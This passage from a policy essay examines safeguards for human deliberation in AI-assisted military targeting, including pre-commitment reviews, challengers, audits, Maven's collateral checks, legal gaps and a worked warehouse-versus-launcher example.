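Reviewers can also look at the images and reports without the software's category or score, write down what the place seems to be, whether to strike it and why, and only then compare their answer with the software's recommendation. This helps people notice facts that nobody thought to list. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Making people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than simple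 explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least.

Committing to an answer first is not enough. Participants in the missile experiments by Holbrook and colleagues did so and still often deferred to the robot. A reviewer who had written reasons and the original video, rather than a brief look at a picture, might be less likely to defer, but nobody seems to have tested this on targeting staff.

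Writing down reasons adds a few minutes to the review of each target. Reviewers who see only places the software nominated can easily guess that it nominated them, so a headquarters would have to mix in ordinary buildings. The practice serves no purpose when reviewers paste in "military activity observed" for every workshop.

### People whose job is to object

A team can assign a challenger to make the best case against each strike, including the case for waiting or using a smaller weapon. The challenger supplies alternatives that people preparing strikes may never raise. The evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought of more and better ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone who was playing a part. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's-advocate unit after the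 surprise attack of 1973, but another attack surprised the country in 2023.

Assigning someone to raise objections takes one person's time in each discussion. The role becomes a formality once colleagues learn to sit through the objections and carry on. Giving it to whoever has the strongest doubts would help, as would requiring the approver to answer the best objection in writing.

Civilian-harm specialists and lawyers can do more if their objection suspends the strike until a commander reads it and overrules it in writing. Their work then supports both accurate targeting and the power to refuse a strike. The suspension has to be automatic because advice can get lost, as the Kandahar lawyer's did at Uruzgan.

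The American civilian-protection programme of 2022 gave deliberation some protection. According to ProPublica, it had around 200 people, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. A former adviser put its budget at $7 million. Teams in regional commands and special operations headquarters were assigned to map civilian life before an attack, keep the no-strike list current, and look into reports of harm afterwards. They could only advise, so a commander could proceed without their agreement.

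Some commanders used them well. Wes Bryant, who worked with the three-person team at the Joint Special Operations Command, says the command's head, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered detailed reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and required changes based on the findings. General Caine wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts from the program". Both are opinions from people inside the system, and no published comparison shows how many lives the programme saved. The Stimson Center, a think tank, found that the military remained slow to compensate victims and that outsiders could not easily monitor some of the new policies.

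Critics of the programme argued that the law and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to adapt quickly. Such hesitation could happen, especially if a specialist can stop a strike but is not accountable for what the enemy does next. Letting the specialist put an objection on record, while making a commander responsible for the final decision, reduces this risk.

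The programme also shows how easily a safeguard can disappear. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of it is gone and that most commands have one adviser or none, though Central Command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Officials cannot formally close the Center without Congress, but Bryant says it has "no mission or mandate or budget". Hegseth also fired the top military lawyers a month after taking office and has called such lawyers "roadblocks". A junior lawyer who saw that happen might hesitate to object, even if the written procedure allows it.

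### Learning from past approvals

Outsiders can audit a random sample of approved and rejected targets by reviewing them again with plenty of time. Audits mainly check accuracy, but auditors can also ask how long each review took and whether anyone proposed an alternative. American laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that technicians have passed as normal. Airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

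Suppose a headquarters approves 500 targets a day and auditors check 50 of them. If 5% of the approvals are wrong and the auditors recognise every error, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one that day. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 39% in a day but 97% over a week. If each check takes 48 minutes, the 50 checks would occupy five people for an eight-hour day. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault soon enough to correct it, but it will miss most individual mistakes.

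An audit can also become an excuse for checking less. The Israeli army reportedly used one this way after it checked a sample of Lavender's targets and found that 10% were wrong. It could instead have looked for what distinguished the wrong targets from the rest.

Comparing expected with actual harm gives staff feedback that remote targeting usually lacks, which should make later estimates more accurate. Before a strike, staff record how many civilians they expect to kill or injure, and afterwards investigators count how many were killed or injured. If staff estimated 0.2 deaths for each of a hundred strikes, they expected 20 deaths in total. If investigators find 60, the method is missing something, perhaps people who sleep at their workplace, and planners should be suspicious of the next low estimate.

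Official totals of civilian deaths are not enough on their own. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but left deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific out of the count. A total also doesn't show whether staff had expected those deaths. To judge the software as well, investigators would need the Pentagon to record and disclose which strikes the software assisted.

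The comparison takes investigators' time and sometimes requires access to places the enemy controls. It fails if the force counts casualties badly, and Bryant told ProPublica that every command's first response to an allegation was "No, we didn't kill civilians." It also fails if officials record every dead man as a fighter.

### Checks inside the software

Some of these checks can run automatically. Palantir demonstrated one, the Collateral Concern Check, in 2025. As Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it, the software searches near a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians gather. The search always includes the American no-strike list. The customer chooses the other data, the search distance and how many times the check must run. Another tool can search photographs, aid groups' reports and social media posts for signs of civilians, which a person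 then confirms or rejects.

The check gives the reviewer facts quickly, but its settings determine what it can find. Extending the search from 100 metres to 400 covers sixteen times as much ground, because the area grows with the square of the distance. In a city, that could produce a warning for almost every target, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the distance is short and the no-strike list is outdated, the check could return nothing for a target beside an unlisted school. The software should therefore show which sources it searched and how old they were, so that reviewers don't take a blank result as proof that there are no protected sites nearby.

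Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened the final review of planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst spots an error in Maven and removes the target, the false record remains in the database and could be used for a later target list. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

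No published figures show how many errors the new tools catch. The military could measure this by running the tools on old target lists that contain known mistakes, including the list with the school.

### A machine that raises objections

A more ambitious program could take the challenger's role by producing objections, for example that the latest image is seven years old, that the yard has playground markings, and that the building would be empty on Friday. A language model could already write these. Whether they help deliberation depends on how people respond to them.

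Suppose five records in a list of 1,000 are wrong in a way that matters, and the program catches 90% of wrong records but also flags 5% of sound ones. It would flag about 54 records, four or five of them correctly. Reviewing all 54 at 48 minutes each would take five or six people one day, a small effort to prevent several strikes on the wrong building. Letting a machine delay strikes is safer than letting it clear them, because wrongly flagging a record only adds a check, while wrongly approving one can kill people.

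Eleven out of twelve objections would be wrong, so busy reviewers may start to dismiss them with a stock reply, or have another program write the reply. They may also treat the lack of an objection as clearance, as staff apparently did with Maven before Minab. A headquarters could use the program as a reason to do without a human challenger, even though the program and the target list may depend on the same inaccurate database.

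A program that mentions the frightened conscripts in the workshop helps the approver as a good junior officer would. But it replaces deliberation if the approver lets it decide how much the conscripts should matter, or accepts its judgement without being able to explain that judgement. As a precaution, people could write their own objections before seeing the program's. This keeps them practised at noticing problems, and the headquarters learns which kinds of problem people and the program each tend to miss. The approver should then have to answer the strongest objection personally.

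### Extending human control to advice

Amoroso and colleagues offer a principle that would unify many of these safeguards. They start from an ICRC condition for autonomous weapons, that people must be able to judge whether a weapon will attack only lawful targets and intervene if necessary. They then extend meaningful human control to software that only advises. People must be able to check whether the software has perceived things correctly, form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations, assess the likely effects of acting on them, and choose which to accept.

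They propose three measures to make this possible. Designers should slow the process down at high-stakes decisions and present information in a form people can interpret. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism", so that officers neither believe the marketing nor accept advice only when it fits their prejudices.

The condition covers facts well and implies enough time to consider them, but it addresses the other requirements of deliberation less fully. Filtering a recommendation is different from stopping a strike, and, like Drinkall's definition, the condition does not require anyone to consider leaving the target alone. Amoroso and colleagues do note that refusal is harder because an officer who wrongly overrules the software takes the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software.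 A force that wants officers to refuse when necessary would have to protect those who stop a strike in good faith, even if the target later proves genuine.

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source, and disregard it. It also wants armed forces to preserve enough time and space for deliberation. It warns about software that combines several steps people used to carry out separately. The user may then have only to decide whether to trust the system. Showing the identification, the casualty estimate and the choice of weapon separately would let a reviewer accept one and dispute another.

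*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) makes six recommendations. Armed forces and companies should study the operational risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, and train users against bias and loss of skill. They should work harder to minimise civilian harm, so that military necessity does not crowd out humanitarian concerns. They should address the gradual effects of software on reasoning, and adopt safeguards that keep proportionality a human judgement. Governments should expand their talks on autonomous weapons to cover decision support. These aims are sound, but most do not specify a procedure. A headquarters could run a training course, declare that people remain central, and still give each reviewer only 20 seconds. The limits, expiry dates and powers to stop a strike would make the recommendations easier to enforce.

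### What the current rules cover

The law of armed conflict already applies to strikes that software helps to plan. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported findings on Minab show a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school, because American forces did not take all feasible precautions. It adds that governments must investigate possible war crimes by their own forces and make reparation for violations. The law sets duties and consequences, but does not specify how many reviewers a headquarters must employ or how old the images it uses may be.

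The main American policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, is narrower. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It treats finding and prioritising targets as functions of a weapon system, so a separate program like Maven, which sends recommendations to a headquarters, probably falls outside it. Even if the directive applied, the word "appropriate" sets no minimum time or standard of evidence.

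The UN weapons talks have the same gap. Dorsey notes that they have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. A draft definition from November 2024 covers systems that identify or select a target and attack it "without intervention by a human user", so it leaves out software whose user must approve each strike. The mandate for the 2026 sessions also concerns autonomous weapons. Dorsey suggests the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee as a better forum for discussing decision-support systems. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024, though its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

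Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but accept that relations between the major powers make one unlikely for now. Their second choice is to write the extended principle into national doctrine and military manuals, which might later lead to customary law. This would be quicker, but a government could reverse the change just as quickly, and the fate of the American civilian-harm programme suggests that some might do so.

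Congress has discussed the problem more than it has regulated it. Witnesses told a September hearing that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The draft provisions on Minab would make the Pentagon hand over its findings. A 2023 bill would have required meaningful human control over nuclear launches, but it did not cover software that recommends conventional targets. Neither measure sets a standard for reviewing such recommendations.

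Rules that only require a person to approve each strike would not close the gap. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that a person at the end of the process may only appear to have control. She favours attention to a system's whole life, from preparing the data to evaluating its use. For decision support, that would include attention to whoever chooses the search distance and decides which databases the software may read.

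### A warehouse and a launcher

Two hypothetical targets show how the safeguards can work together. One is a warehouse that has stood on the same corner for thirty years and appears in the records as an army store. The other is a missile launcher that a drone has just spotted beside an orchard. The times given are rough estimates. They are total working time across all staff for the warehouse, but elapsed time for the launcher, because several people work on it at once.

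| Step | Warehouse | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| An officer judges the urgency | 2 | 1 |
| Analysts renew expired facts | 60 | 3 |
| First reviewer gives reasons, then sees the software's verdict | 25 | 1 |
| Second reviewer does the same separately | 25 | 0 (alongside the first) |
| Civilian-harm specialist finds out who is nearby | 30 | 2 |
| Lawyer advises | 15 | 0 (alongside the specialist) |
| Challenger argues against the strike | 15 | 1 |
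| Approver decides | 15 | 2 |
| Total minutes | 187 | 10 |

The officer sees no reason to hurry with the warehouse and puts it in the slow queue. Its last image has expired, so analysts request another, which may take a day to arrive. They also find a business listing for a furniture shop at the same address. The first reviewer writes that the vans outside look commercial, but the second thinks they belong to the army. The specialist learns that the shop closes at six and that a watchman sleeps there. The challenger asks whether the army still uses the building at all. Nobody knows, so the approver refuses the strike for now and asks for a week's observation.

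At 187 minutes per target, the hypothetical 100 reviewers could handle about 256 such buildings a day. A list of 1,000 would take them roughly four working days, plus the time spent waiting for images and settling disagreements.

The launcher is handled differently. A second sensor shows missile tubes, which rules out a water tanker. The two reviewers state their reasons aloud on separate channels before the software's score appears. The specialist runs a collateral check and finds a farmhouse 90 metres away, and the drone's camera shows two people in the yard. The challenger asks whether the crew is preparing to fire or only parking. The approver decides to follow the launcher until it passes the farmhouse, but to strike at once if the crew raises the tubes. The ten minutes are less than the 18 minutes the Ukrainians reportedly took to hit a suspected launcher.

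If the crew raises the tubes in the fourth minute, the approver skips the remaining steps and decides based on what the cameras show. An auditor can later check whether the emergency was real. Skipping steps works only because the team is already on shift and has agreed in advance which steps it may skip. If three launchers appear at once, the headquarters needs three teams or has to choose which launcher to leave until later.
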